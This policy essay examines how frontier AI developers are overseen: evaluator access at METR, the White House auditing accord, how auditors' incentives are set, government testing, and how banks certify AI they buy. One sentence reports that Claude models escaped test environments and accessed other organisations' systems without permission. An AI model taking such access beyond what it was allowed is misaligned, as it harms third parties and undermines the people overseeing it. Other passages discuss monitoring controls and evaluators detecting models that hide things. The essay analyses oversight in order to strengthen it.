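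METR has since worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should understand how tests of AI can go wrong, own no shares in the developer, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

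Wider access should make evaluators more competent, as Anthropic's planted-fault exercise suggested. Evaluators who work alongside employees can also learn about tests the developer ran but left out of its report.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its research centre also hosts some of those employees.

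Gyges is right about authority. US law lets bank examiners inspect a bank's records without the bank's consent, and their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. By contrast, if METR writes a harsh report, Anthropic can still release the model and end the arrangement.

METR's work can still be useful because METR can take its criticism to customers, investors and legislators, whereas bank examiners usually have to keep their findings confidential. This will influence a developer more if METR can publish before the release, and if ending the arrangement would embarrass the company more than the report did.

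Ties can also bias evaluators against a developer. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Evaluators who share that worry might overstate a risk, while those with friends at the developer might play it down. Publishing the evidence behind each finding helps with both problems, because people with other views can check it.

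OpenAI made a smaller commitment on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

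### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Six companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
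- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

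The four layers resemble the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added. The internal team will be more like a bank's risk staff or its internal auditors, depending on whom it reports to.

The accord had no deadlines, so in December the companies agreed with the White House on those listed by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

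The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before any audit is complete. The promises are also voluntary. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Under the accord, a company could have its controls assessed by the same firm that designed them. It could also limit the audit to minor risks and let customers mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole model.

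Auditors have a financial reason to accept such terms. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2 million a year and normally keeps the same firm for five years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor $3 million on average. Only six companies have signed the accord, so a specialist auditor would find it hard to replace a lost client.

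The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as meeting the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

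The accord's signatories could copy this design by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than it is for pollution, because a second auditor can measure the true pollution level, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe. Planting known faults and checking whether the auditors find them could replace some of the rechecks.

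Independence doesn't guarantee competence. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science. An accounting firm may be good at checking whether staff followed a procedure but unable to tell whether a model is hiding something. A research group may be better at detecting what a model hides but worse at checking procedures, so an audit probably needs both.

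### What governments can require

Government institutes have no contract to lose, but so far they have mostly tested models with the developers' permission. In 2024 the UK institute now called the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the US government had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

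In August, the White House met leading developers to settle a voluntary framework for testing. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that developers can submit a model up to 30 days before public release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published the framework. Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding the tests are.

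Thirty days is short if people have to read the results. Ten reviewers, each reading 40 records of an agent's work a day, would get through about 8,400 in 21 working days. If they found no failures, and would have noticed any, they could rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 2,800. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could still fail more than 300 times daily. Software can read far more records, but it may miss faults that people would catch.

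European law gives officials more power. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and it lets the European Commission demand access to a model, fine the developer, or have the model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer has searched for a qualified one without success.

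California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and doesn't require an outside audit. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because they are harder to break.

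New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, places an office for overseeing large AI developers inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so New York may provide the most direct test of whether financial supervisors can oversee AI.

A regulator with legal power can make a developer change its systems, but it must also understand those systems. The ECB could require changes to banks' capital models because its inspectors could find the faults. An AI regulator with the same powers but no such staff would have to rely on the developer's explanations.

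### What a bank can check for itself

A bank has good reason to look for faults in an AI system it buys, because it may bear the losses. But it often can't see how the supplier built the system. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve still describes understanding a bought model's design, development data and performance as sound practice. That guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank that buys a language model has the same difficulty and remains responsible for the risks.

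Banks can test how a bought model performs on their own work. They could also require the supplier, by contract, to notify them of updates, keep the old version available during testing, and share outside audits. A large bank may get these terms, while a small one usually has to accept the standard contract. Neither can find out much about how the model would behave for other customers, and refusing to buy the model doesn't stop its release.

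Kelly argues that it is wasteful for every bank to test the same product with so little information, and proposes a non-profit body to certify AI models. Suppliers would let it examine their algorithms and training data under strict confidentiality agreements, access they would never give to each customer. The idea builds on a 2020 FDIC proposal for voluntary certification. Banks would still have to test and monitor their own use of a certified product, but they could skip much of the general testing.

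Kelly thinks such a body might be the only way to get effective independent certification, because no private institution would be allowed to see the suppliers' secrets. This now looks too strong, since Anthropic is giving METR employee-like access. But METR can't review every supplier this way, and its reports aren't designed to help a bank judge whether a product suits a particular job.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US securities brokers regulate themselves. FINRA has influence because the law requires most brokers to belong to it, and it can fine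 or expel them. A voluntary body would find it much harder to fail a model, because the developer could leave and sell the model without a certificate.

If suppliers funded a single certifier, they would still be paying for their own audits, but the certifier wouldn't have to compete for clients by being lenient. The suppliers might instead gain control of its board or standards. A levy on both suppliers and customers, with a majority of directors from neither group, would make that less likely.

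Certificates also go out of date. Desai describes a new scheme that combines an accountant's examination of a supplier's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. If the supplier releases a new version every month, two out of three versions will go into use without a fresh test. A certificate should therefore state which version it covers and list the changes that invalidate it.

The greatest danger is that many banks would rely on the same certificate and stop testing the product themselves. Suppose the certifier finds 80 percent of serious faults, while a single bank, which can test only the finished product, finds 10 percent. If 20 banks test independently and share their results, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them finds a given fault. The certifier alone would therefore do slightly worse than the banks together, and any fault it missed would affect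 every bank at once. If the banks kept testing alongside the certifier, the chance of finding a given fault would rise to about 98 percent.

Real banks would run similar tests and miss many of the same faults, so their testing would add less. But they would see how the product behaves in real work, which a certifier can't fully reproduce. A certifier could therefore require every bank that relies on a certificate to report the faults it finds, and suspend the certificate when the reports point to a serious problem.
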